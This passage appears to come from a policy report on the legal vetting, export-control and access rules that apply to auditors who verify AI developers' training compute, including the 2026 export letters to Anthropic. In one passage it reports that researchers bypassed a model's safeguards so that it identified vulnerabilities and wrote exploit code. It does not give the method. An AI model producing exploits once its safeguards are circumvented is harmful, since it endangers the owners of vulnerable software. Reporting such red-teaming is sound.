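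Many leading developers are based in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) regulates background reports on a person's character, reputation and way of life. An employer that buys such a report from an outside agency must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get the person's written permission and let them request a copy. A person whose rights the employer violates can sue for actual losses or $10,000, whichever is greater. The Act relaxes the notice and consent rules when an employer already suspects wrongdoing, but not for routine screening.

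The Act's employment rules concern people a company is considering as employees, so it is less clear how they apply when a developer orders a report on an auditor who works for another firm. It is safer for the audit firm to order the report itself. California also generally bars employers from using credit reports, except for jobs that involve access to trade secrets. That exception should cover people who read run logs, but probably not someone who sees only a chip count the developer has already published.

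Discrimination law limits what a firm may do with the answers. Federal immigration law forbids most employers to turn away citizens, refugees and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act also bans discrimination by national origin. Its exception for jobs covered by a government security programme would not apply to a private firm's own vetting scheme. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 in civil penalties to settle claims that its export-compliance checks had discriminated against non-citizens.

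A client's wishes don't excuse an audit firm from liability for discrimination. If a developer asks for a team without Chinese-born auditors and the firm agrees, the firm could be liable to the people it removes. Most employment law doesn't cover self-employed auditors, but an older civil-rights statute protects the right to make contracts, and some appeals courts have applied it to private discrimination against non-citizens. The firm can best protect itself by asking everyone at a given level the same questions and recording the conduct or contact that led to each refusal. Even then, questions about foreign relatives will affect immigrants more, so the firm should be able to explain why the job requires those questions.

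Privacy law adds further duties. Under California's consumer privacy act, job applicants and contractors can ask a large company what data it holds about them, and the company may collect only what is reasonably necessary. Illinois requires written consent before a private company takes someone's fingerprints. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether monitoring staff in these two states is feasible. In the EU, data-protection authorities doubt that job applicants can freely consent to intrusive checks, and private firms may process criminal records only where EU or national law allows it.

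### Keeping a counterintelligence check secret

These disclosure duties let an auditor correct ordinary errors in her report, such as an agency confusing her with a convicted fraudster of the same name. But they work badly when the report concerns espionage. If investigators find that an applicant has been meeting a man they know to be a foreign intelligence officer, she would learn from her copy of the report that they are watching him, and could warn him or prepare an innocent explanation.

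Tom Lyons, who spent his career at the CIA and co-founded a group that counters economic espionage, gave *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) in April. Just Security quotes him as telling the committee that "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate." Companies that fear having to share an assessment may skip the check.

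A firm could use its own investigators instead of an outside agency, since the main ICRAA duties apply to reports from agencies. This is easier for a developer that has hired former intelligence officers than for an audit firm. It is only a partial solution, because California still requires employers to hand over many of the public records they collect themselves, and the privacy act gives people a general right to see their data. The most serious problem is that the developer would hold a private dossier on the person auditing it.

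Just Security suggests two other remedies. One is for Congress to override the procedural parts of California's law, and similar state laws, for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. The obvious objection is that innocent people would lose the chance to correct mistakes. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires an employer to give someone a copy of an agency's report before rejecting her because of it, so Congress would have to amend that law too. A statute written for employees would also have to mention outside auditors expressly.

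The other remedy is for the government to run the check, keep the sensitive material and give the company only a recommendation. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) makes this possible in principle. It was issued in early June and gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect advanced AI. Those partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting.

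The deadline was 3 October 2026. The memorandum doesn't require agencies to announce the partnerships or to include vetting in any of them, so a company could be receiving this help without outsiders knowing. The clause doesn't exclude audit firms, but its purpose is to secure the technology, and developers are the most obvious partners for that. The memorandum creates no exception to state or federal employment law. It also orders work on a reserve of outside AI experts who could assist the government. The reserve might eventually supply verifiers, but the memorandum doesn't specify how officials would vet them.

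A government recommendation would be the most informative check, but also the hardest to contest. Unlike someone refused a clearance, an auditor rejected on a confidential recommendation might not get reasons or an appeal, and might never learn that the government was involved. The suspension of clearances at Chris Krebs's company shows how an administration could use such a power against its critics. To keep the government from having an informal veto over who audits AI companies, any such scheme would need a cleared reviewer outside the agency who could read the evidence and overrule the recommendation.

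### Experts appointed by the EU AI Office

European law puts more weight on independence from AI companies than on foreign ties. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, appoint experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. The Commission can demand access to the model for this purpose, including its source code. The experts must have relevant technical expertise, be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively.

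The Commission can choose experts from the scientific panel that advises it on such models, or appoint others who meet the same conditions. An implementing regulation of March 2025 provides for a panel of up to 60 people. Members must publicly declare their interests and may not take instructions from anyone. Article 92 also calls for separate implementing rules on how the Commission selects experts and involves them in evaluations.

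The confidentiality duties in Article 78 bind an appointed expert, but the Act does not require a background check, such as a review of her debts or foreign contacts, before she reads source code. The Commission's general security rules require a clearance only if she needs EU classified information marked Confidential or higher. A developer might reasonably find this too little vetting for someone who will handle checkpoints.

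The independence test is still worth copying, because American clearance guidelines contain nothing as direct. But it shrinks the pool of candidates, since many people who can assess a scheduler log learned to do so at a large developer, and the Act doesn't specify how long ago such a job must have ended.

### When the developer objects to a person

Suppose an auditor discovers that someone altered the utilisation logs at one company. Her firm then assigns her to a second developer, which objects to her on security grounds, citing a relative abroad. The objection might be sincere. But if the developer can reject her and her replacements without giving evidence, it can keep doing so until it gets a team that asks fewer questions. Auditors would soon learn that a reputation for persistence loses them work, even if developers seldom used the veto.

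The audit firm shouldn't make the final decision either, since it wants to keep its fee and may have nobody else with the right skills. A regulator or licensing body is better placed to decide. There is a precedent in international arbitration, where a party that doubts an arbitrator's independence can challenge the appointment, and an institution or a court normally rules on the challenge if the other side disagrees. Under European law, the Commission already chooses which experts to appoint, and Article 92 gives developers no right to reject them. In the United States, the Commerce Department could try to write a challenge procedure into its licensing rules if the FRONTIER Act passed.

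Under such a procedure, the developer would have a few days to object in writing on security or conflict-of-interest grounds and to supply evidence. If it missed the deadline, the auditor would start work. A cleared official would examine any classified evidence. The audit firm would choose any replacement, and the developer could not use the delay to shorten the audit.

The amount of evidence needed to exclude an auditor should depend on what the auditor would see. A reasonable doubt should be enough to keep an auditor away from model weights until the regulator decides, because a stolen checkpoint can't be recovered, while an auditor excluded by mistake can usually be replaced. A leak of chip counts or average utilisation would do much less harm, so an auditor who sees only those should keep working unless the developer proves its case.

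These rules would achieve little if a developer could dismiss the whole firm instead. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose their own annual auditors, so a developer that disliked a particular person could hire a different firm the following year. American public companies must already disclose a change of financial auditor within four business days, along with certain disagreements that preceded it. A similar duty for AI developers would let a regulator ask the departing firm what it had been trying to see.

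## Export-control limits on what an auditor may be shown

US export law can bar a developer from showing an auditor a particular file even if she has passed every background check. Whether it does depends on what the file contains and on her citizenship or residence. Unlike the clearance rules, export law already applies to compute verification, because it covers any company that shares controlled technical information for any reason. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, so developers' lawyers tend to be cautious. An auditor who knows the rules can tell when a developer is using them as an excuse to withhold a file.

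### Five questions before anyone opens a file

An export lawyer would normally work through these questions in order:

1. Do the Export Administration Regulations or the arms regulations cover the item?
2. Is it "technology" that someone would need to develop or produce a controlled item?
3. Is it already published?
4. Who will receive it?
5. If the law requires a licence, does the developer have one or qualify for an exception?

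The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial goods, software and technology, including those with military uses. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other "defence articles". ITAR also controls "technical data", meaning information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify a defence article. Technical data includes anything under an invention secrecy order, so a secrecy order on a patent application for a network design could bring the design under ITAR. A commercial model's training records will almost always fall under the EAR unless a secrecy order covers them or the developer built the model for a weapon.

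The EAR define "technology" as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, or for related work such as installing or repairing it. It can be a drawing, a table, a conversation or something a visitor learns by looking at a machine. But the Commerce Control List, which sets out the items that need a licence for some destinations, mostly covers only "required" technology, the part "peculiarly responsible" for the performance that put the item on the list. An advanced AI chip is on the list because of its arithmetic speed, so the design of its arithmetic units is required technology, but a drawing of its mounting bracket is not.

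BIS also reads "use" narrowly, to mean operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing all together. Instructions that cover only how to operate a machine don't qualify unless the list entry mentions operation separately, although operation alone is enough under ITAR.

Information falls outside the Export Administration Regulations if it is published, meaning that anyone can get it and pass it on freely. If the developer publicly reports that it used 30,000 chips for 90 days, anyone may read those two figures. The logs behind them remain unpublished even if the developer shows them to an auditor under a nondisclosure agreement.

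Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a Brazilian auditor reads a controlled design in San Francisco, the developer has exported it to Brazil. A Brazilian-born auditor with American citizenship or a green card isn't a foreign person, so showing them the design isn't an export. ITAR is stricter because it counts every country where a foreign person holds or has held citizenship.

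Britain and the EU have no general deemed-export rule. Their controls mainly cover technology that leaves their territory, so a Brazilian could read a British company's design in London without this counting as an export to Brazil. If the design came from the United States, the EAR would still apply to it in London.

The lawyer also checks the auditor and her firm against the government's lists of restricted parties. A 2025 rule would extend some of those restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed entities, but the Bureau of Industry and Security has suspended the rule through 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026). An audit firm with a listed majority owner could therefore pass the check in December 2026 and fail it in mid-January 2027.

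Whether the developer needs a licence depends on the item and the destination. Items that are subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but not on the control list, known as EAR99, usually need no licence unless they are bound for an embargoed country, a restricted recipient or a forbidden use such as a weapons programme. For listed technology, the developer may qualify for a licence exception or have to apply for a licence that covers the auditor. The developer is the exporter when it shows the auditor a file, but her firm is the exporter if she emails that file to a colleague abroad.

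### Floor plans, interconnects and training configurations

A **floor plan with chip counts** should cause the least trouble. Knowing that a hall holds 30,000 chips doesn't help anyone make one, so the count is probably not "technology" at all. A full engineering plan with power and cooling comes closer to qualifying, but it mostly describes equipment that isn't on the control list, and it covers only installation, one of the six activities that together make up "use". A developer may have good security reasons to withhold the plan, but export law will seldom be a reason to do so.

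**Interconnect design details** are much more likely to need a licence. The control list includes equipment specially designed to combine computers through external links faster than 2 gigabytes per second, though it excludes passive cables and ordinary network controllers. A 400-gigabit link, common in AI clusters, carries 50 gigabytes per second. The schematics of a custom switch could therefore be required technology, as could design files for the chips and servers. A verifier can usually avoid the licensing question by asking only for link speeds and group sizes, which don't reveal how to build the equipment.

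Licence requirements can also depend on where the auditor reads the file. BIS's chip rules of 2022 and 2023 left deemed exports out of their special licence requirement, so a company could show a foreign engineer in California some chip technology that it would need a licence to email to her home country. Older controls on computers and interconnects did not exclude deemed exports. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a rule of November 2026 added licence requirements for advanced computing items, and related technology, going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. A lawyer would now have to check whether the exclusion still stands before relying on it.

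A **training configuration** is commercially valuable but usually unlikely to be export-controlled. Its learning rates and batch sizes help someone develop an AI model, and the control list no longer has an entry for AI models. Its instructions for dividing the model among the chips concern how to operate a cluster, which on its own doesn't count as "use". The file would most likely be EAR99, so the developer could normally show it to the Brazilian auditor without a licence. The developer might need one if the file contained controlled source code or revealed how a custom chip works, but could remove those lines and show her the rest.

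### Model weights and the AI Diffusion Rule

Model weights were on the control list for a while. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and created entry 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Published weights were exempt.

Under this rule, whether a checkpoint was a listed item would have depended on the compute total that the verifier wanted to use the checkpoint to confirm. As in the earlier example, a small error in the utilisation figure could put a run declared at 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP over the threshold. A cautious developer would therefore have treated any run near the threshold as controlled until the audit was over.

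The problem never arose, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not enforce the rule. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but that month the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told his enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months, although some later commentary treats it as gone from May 2025. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it with effect from 19 November 2026, and Morrison Foerster confirms that entry 4E091 was removed with it.

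No list entry now singles out model weights, but unpublished weights are probably still subject to the EAR. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. In most cases, a developer could presumably treat them as EAR99 and show them to a foreign auditor without a licence, provided the auditor wasn't from an embargoed country or on a restricted list. Weights would then have less protection under export law than the schematics of the network switches used to train the model. BIS can still restrict a particular model by letter, as it did in June 2026.

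### The June 2026 letters to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

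On 12 June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter restricting exports of two of its models. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, Anthropic would need an individual licence before exporting either model to any country or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement included deemed exports, so it covered Anthropic's foreign employees in California. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company didn't comply.

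This order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to impose a licence requirement on one company privately and immediately, without the usual public rulemaking. BIS had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip companies from supplying particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the tool is not new but the breadth of this order is unprecedented.

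The letter restricted only foreign persons, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work, according to Rozenshtein. Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. It still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Kessler later told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. He also said it had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to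 S&P Global (2026).

Lutnick partly relented in a second letter on 26 June, which removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 where the recipient was an organisation listed in an annex, one of its foreign employees, or one of Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the exemption in full. Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction, so Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because it had a short list of known users. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the terms if circumstances changed.

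On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the risk that they would reach the wrong hands (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. In the meantime it had changed its privacy policy so it could collect users' citizenship and nationality, HSF Kramer notes. If another such letter arrives, a developer with those records might be able to block only foreign users, including foreign auditors.

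### The legal grounds and the case against them

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick relied on. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. Officials feared that such services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

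The second provision fits the government's fear better than it fits the order, because it concerns named countries and the letter also barred Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence of the models' cyber abilities gave officials some basis for concern, but finds no precedent for using this provision against every foreign person.

A more basic objection is that answering someone's prompts may not export anything. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of computers and software as outside the EAR. Under them, a company could let foreigners use software on its American server if they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Someone who sends Fable a question gets text back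 and never sees its weights or code. BIS also explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone doesn't count as a release, according to *Harvard Law Review*.

The government's best argument for treating a chatbot's answers as a release is probably distillation, in which someone puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains another on the replies. If distillation can copy much of what a model does, access starts to look like a slow transfer of the model. But the EAR exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct something like the original source code from it. A *Harvard Law Review* piece argues that if this possibility doesn't make object code a release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chatbot's answers one.

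Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He distinguishes controlling a model's weights from controlling its outputs or access to it. An answer that explained how to build a controlled hacking tool might itself be controlled technology. That could justify blocking certain answers, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and didn't identify any controlled items that they would help someone build. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, before the letter's text was public. Now that it is, the sceptics seem to have the stronger case.

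Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 Act and other law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The company dropped the case once access returned, as its own lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court decided the question. No ruling therefore prevents BIS from sending a similar letter, and Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal".

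The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority by extending export controls to a foreign person who reaches a controlled item through a network connection. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and the Senate sent it to its banking committee. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a companion bill in December, but the House bill was still in committee in August (Policy Soup's *Remote Access Security Act*). Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm a power an agency already claims.

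BIS has since restricted some remote computing indirectly, by controlling the supply of chips. Its November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so 750 of them reach the threshold. An auditor who reads logs over a network uses almost none of that capacity, but the rule could matter if a Chinese-owned audit firm wanted to repeat part of a training run on a large foreign cluster.

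### If the auditor reads logs but never queries the model

Suppose the Brazilian auditor had been checking Fable 5's training compute on 12 June. The letter named the Mythos and Fable models, not scheduler logs. Under its terms, she could have kept reading chip counts, link speeds and utilisation figures, because the answers to the five questions had not changed for those records since the day before. The episode therefore does little to justify a developer keeping every foreign national away from its logs.

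A late checkpoint of Fable is nearly the same as the finished model, so showing it to the auditor would have required an export licence even if she never ran it. This would have stopped her from repeating part of the training run. An American colleague could have repeated it instead, but he couldn't have let her query the resulting model.

She might also have used the model without realising it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the restriction could reach foreign employees and contractors whose office software passes their requests to a restricted model. Developers use their own models for much of their internal work. If the log viewer's search box sent her questions to Fable, each search could have counted as an export. An auditor should ask which model, if any, the developer's tools use, and should have a fallback search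 tool that doesn't use a model.

The 26 June exemptions restored access to Mythos for foreign employees of Anthropic and the organisations listed in the annex, but they would not have helped an audit firm that was not listed. The firm's foreign staff would have had to rely on engineers employed by the company under audit for any check that involved the model. A regulator that expects to use foreign auditors should ask for their firm to be named on any such list.

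In a future "is informed" letter, BIS could try to name a model's training code or configuration as well as the model, and the letter would take effect without warning. An audit contract should therefore let the firm replace a barred auditor and should extend the deadline for as long as the restriction lasts.

### What goes into a technology control plan

A technology control plan is a company's written rules for keeping export-controlled technology from people who aren't allowed to have it. The EAR don't generally require one, but BIS often requires one as a condition of a licence to share technology with a foreign employee. Cleared defence contractors may also need one if they employ foreign nationals or have foreign owners. No rule yet requires a plan for an AI audit, but one would be worth writing because it would settle most arguments before the auditors arrive. Even with a plan, the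 developer still needs a licence wherever the EAR require one.

The table shows how the usual elements apply to a three-person audit of the 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP run. Two auditors are American and the third is the Brazilian.

| Element | What the plan contains | In the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Each item's classification, with the reason for it | Logs and link speeds are unlisted; switch schematics are listed |
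| Responsible people | An export officer and a deputy who can stop access | One contact at the developer and one at the audit firm |
| Authorised readers | Each person's export status and what he or she may see | All three read the logs; only the Americans may open the schematics |
| Screening | Checks against restricted-party lists, and any further vetting | The audit firm repeats the list search on the day before the visit |
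| Physical security | Rooms, badges and escorts | A reading room away from the hardware laboratories |
| Information security | Accounts, folders, encryption and access records | Separate accounts, so the Brazilian's login cannot open the schematics |
| Briefing | Training and a signed acknowledgement | The auditors attend, and so do the engineers who will answer their questions |
| Records and checks | Proof of who saw what, which the EAR generally require exporters to keep for five years | A list of every file that each auditor opened |
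| Incidents | Whom to tell, how to contain a mistake, when to report it to BIS | Work stops on the affected file, not on the whole audit |
| Closing | Ending access and accounting for copies | The developer closes the accounts, and both sides sign for the notes |

The scope entry is the most open to abuse, because a developer can hide a file by labeling it "export-controlled" if nobody questions the label. The plan should require the developer to name the control-list entry for each file it withholds and to offer a version without the controlled part. If the auditors still disagree, an outside lawyer can give an opinion quickly. BIS will also classify an item on request, but the answer may arrive after the audit ends.

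### Notes, laptops and remote screens

Conversation is the easiest way to break the rules during a visit. Suppose a Brazilian auditor asks why utilisation fell in the third week, and an engineer explains by drawing the custom switch that failed. If the drawing reveals controlled technology, the developer has exported it to Brazil. The engineer could have said that a network fault idled 4,000 chips for two days, which is all the auditor needs for her calculation. Engineers therefore need a briefing on export controls as much as auditors do. Walking past closed racks is much less of a concern, because the outside of a rack rarely reveals how the equipment was designed.

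Auditors can carry controlled technology out of the building in their notes. The plan can give each auditor a numbered notebook that is checked for controlled details before she leaves. A lawyer whom both sides accept, not the developer's escort, could do the check and report only whether a page contains controlled technology. The American auditors also have to be careful, because one who copies part of a schematic and later shows it to the Brazilian auditor has made the export himself.

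Auditors' own laptops should stay outside the reading room, because an auditor could copy far more onto one than she could write down. The developer can supply a machine that shows only the approved files and has no working ports or internet connection. The auditors need a spreadsheet on that machine to test the developer's arithmetic. At the end of the day, the export officer can release the totals and the unlisted tables to the audit firm.

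An auditor can also export controlled technology later, by travelling with it or emailing it. Taking it abroad on a laptop is an export even if the owner never opens the file, though an exception may cover it. Sending an unclassified file abroad isn't an export under the EAR if the file stays encrypted to an approved standard all the way from sender to recipient, and nobody deliberately stores it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. But if a foreign colleague then opens the file and reads controlled technology in it, that is a release.

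A listed design shown on a **remote screen** would need the same authorisation as a paper copy sent by post, even if the screen blocks downloads. If the Brazilian auditor views such a design from São Paulo, she receives the technology whether or not she can save the file, and the technology has also left the country. The old advisory opinions don't cover this case, because they concerned people who used software without receiving controlled technology. The developer can show her unlisted logs this way without much difficulty.

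The control plan should state where each remote reader will be and who else may be in the room. Sending controlled technology to an American auditor who joins from a hotel in Kuala Lumpur is an export to Malaysia, even though he is not a foreign person. The plan should also forbid automatic transcription and meeting assistants unless the export officer has approved them. These tools can store a copy of the conversation abroad or pass it to a model the auditor isn't allowed to use.

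## Foreign-national auditors and international inspectors

A developer can usually show a foreign verifier run logs that are not on an export-control list without a licence or a clearance. Citizenship becomes a problem when the verifier needs a controlled design, a classified report or a checkpoint of any model that officials restrict. How she can get access to these depends heavily on whom she works for. A Brazilian employed by an American audit firm can use export licences and exceptions, and a British official can also rely on agreements between the two governments. A Chinese government inspector would in practice need a treaty, and no such treaty exists for AI.

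### A foreign employee of a US audit firm

Suppose the Brazilian auditor needs the schematics of a custom network switch, which are on the Commerce Control List. The developer should first look for a licence exception. One exception, TSR, covers technology controlled only for national security reasons, if the technology's entry on the list allows it and the recipient's country belongs to a large group that includes Brazil. The auditor would have to promise in writing not to pass the technology to nationals of certain other countries, and could then see the schematics within days.

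Another exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, covers more kinds of technology but fewer countries. Germany, Japan and South Korea qualify, but Brazil does not. Neither exception covers Chinese nationals, and Just Security finds no comparable exception for them. A Brazilian may also need a licence for advanced chip technology, depending on how the November 2026 rule treats deemed exports.

If no exception applies, the developer must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security for a deemed-export licence. Each application covers one person and includes her resume, which officials study for signs that she might pass the technology to someone else. If the firm replaces her with another Brazilian, the developer has to apply again.

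Under a 1995 executive order, officials have 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, not counting time spent waiting for more information. If the developer applied on the first day of a 90-day training run, the run could end before the auditor had permission to see the schematics. She could continue working with the unlisted logs in the meantime. The firm could avoid the wait by giving the schematics to an American colleague.

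A Chinese auditor would face the same procedure with a much higher risk of refusal, so her firm should settle for link speeds and group sizes wherever it can.

### Arms data and the test of contacts

The arms regulations, ITAR, restrict foreign employees more tightly. An American firm generally needs State Department approval before letting a foreign employee read technical data about a weapon, and the department's policy is to deny applications for Chinese nationals. Just Security suggests that developers may have to exclude them from tests designed to make a model produce weapons information, but not from models in general. An audit firm could likewise exclude them only from work that involves arms data, which checking chip counts and utilisation almost never does.

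Section 126.18 of ITAR (eCFR, *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers*) covers only employees of foreign companies, foreign governments and international organisations that already have permission to receive the data. A San Francisco audit firm can't use it for its own staff. People sometimes cite the section as proof that American law looks at a person's contacts and not her nationality, but it is too narrow to show that.

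Suppose the State Department has licensed a developer to send a London audit firm technical data about a cluster built for a weapons programme. The firm may share the data with a regular employee who signs a nondisclosure agreement, meets some other conditions, and is a national only of NATO or EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland.

Some firms can't sort their staff by nationality because their own country's law forbids it. Since 2011, the State Department has let them either rely on a clearance from the host government or screen employees for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries and have them sign a nondisclosure agreement. Akin Gump's *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* (2011) reports that the earlier rules had effectively forced foreign companies to collect employees' nationalities and countries of birth, which conflicted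 with human-rights, privacy and labour laws abroad.

The rule's test of contacts presumes a risk of diversion if an employee has substantive contacts with people from China or certain other countries, unless the State Department decides otherwise. Read literally, the test could cover an auditor who phones her mother in Shenzhen every week, even if she reports every call. A private scheme that borrows the test should probably drop the presumption for ordinary family contact.

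### Classified access for people who are not citizens

Non-citizens can't get an ordinary American clearance. If the government hires an audit firm for classified work, the firm can request a Limited Access Authorization for a foreign employee. A Defense Department checklist reproduced by ATO Pathways limits these to rare cases in which the employee has a special skill that is urgently needed and no American who holds or could get a clearance is available. The employee must not represent a foreign government and can't have access while the request is pending.

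DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* describes the procedure for authorizing a foreign national. The firm first gets an export licence or a written decision that the information may be disclosed to the person. The official responsible for the contract endorses the application, and the firm supplies a technology control plan. Investigators then conduct the investigation normally used for Top Secret, although the authorization goes no higher than Secret. The authorization covers one programme or project and expires when that work ends.

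A Limited Access Authorization will seldom be worth the trouble for compute verification. It would probably take at least as long as a new contractor's Top Secret clearance, which takes eight months, because the export or disclosure decision comes first and investigators may have to check records abroad. It also excludes intelligence information, so a foreign auditor could not use it to read reports on who is trying to steal a developer's weights.

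### An official of an allied government

Suppose the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sends an engineer to San Francisco to check a developer's compute. She would need the developer's consent, because the institute has no legal power to demand American companies' records. Export law would be a smaller obstacle for her than for a Brazilian. In April 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed many of its licence requirements for Britain and Australia, and License Exception GOV lets "cooperating governments" receive some other controlled items for official use.

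An official from the EU's AI Office has more legal power than a visiting British engineer. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts the office's published powers to demand information and evaluate models with the classified threshold in Executive Order 14409. It adds that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. A developer might accept the engineer more readily because she is not a regulator, but it could also end her access if her questions became awkward.

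If the engineer needs classified American information, her access depends on a security agreement between her government and the United States. Britain signed one in 1961, and the EU has had one since 2007. These agreements require the receiving government to protect the information roughly as the sender would, use it only for the agreed purpose, and get the sender's consent before passing it to a third country.

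Some security agreements allow each government to rely on the other's vetting, an arrangement often called mutual recognition of clearances. If a British engineer needs classified American information, British officials vet her and confirm her clearance to the Americans through official channels. An American official must then decide that the information may go to Britain and that she needs it for her task. If she already has a clearance, arranging a visit typically takes several weeks, but the decision to disclose has no fixed deadline. She can't see anything marked "NOFORN", meaning not releasable to foreign nationals, unless the agency that produced it agrees to change the marking.

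A British audit firm can have its facility clearance confirmed in a similar way. DCSA requires the confirmation to go through the two governments and renews it every year. An American contractor must also have export authorization before it negotiates or awards the work.

Security agreements for classified information don't cover unclassified company records. If the Commerce Department holds a copy of a developer's run log, the Trade Secrets Act restricts what officials may share with the British government. Competition regulators handle a similar problem by asking merging companies for waivers, which let American and European officials discuss the companies' confidential files. An AI developer could sign a similar waiver for its compute records to avoid being inspected separately by each government.

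### The UK institute's access to American models

The June 2026 export letter to Anthropic made no exception for allied governments, so its terms covered the institute's foreign staff. The EU was affected too. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost that access days later. The controls ended on 30 June, but the institute's difficulties returned in September.

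Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the institute for testing. Similar American organisations did receive it, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the *Financial Times*. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the institute until American officials had tested them.

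Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. This makes some sense, since a model that can find software flaws may find them in American networks first. But it is an argument about who tests first and gives no reason to exclude the British altogether.

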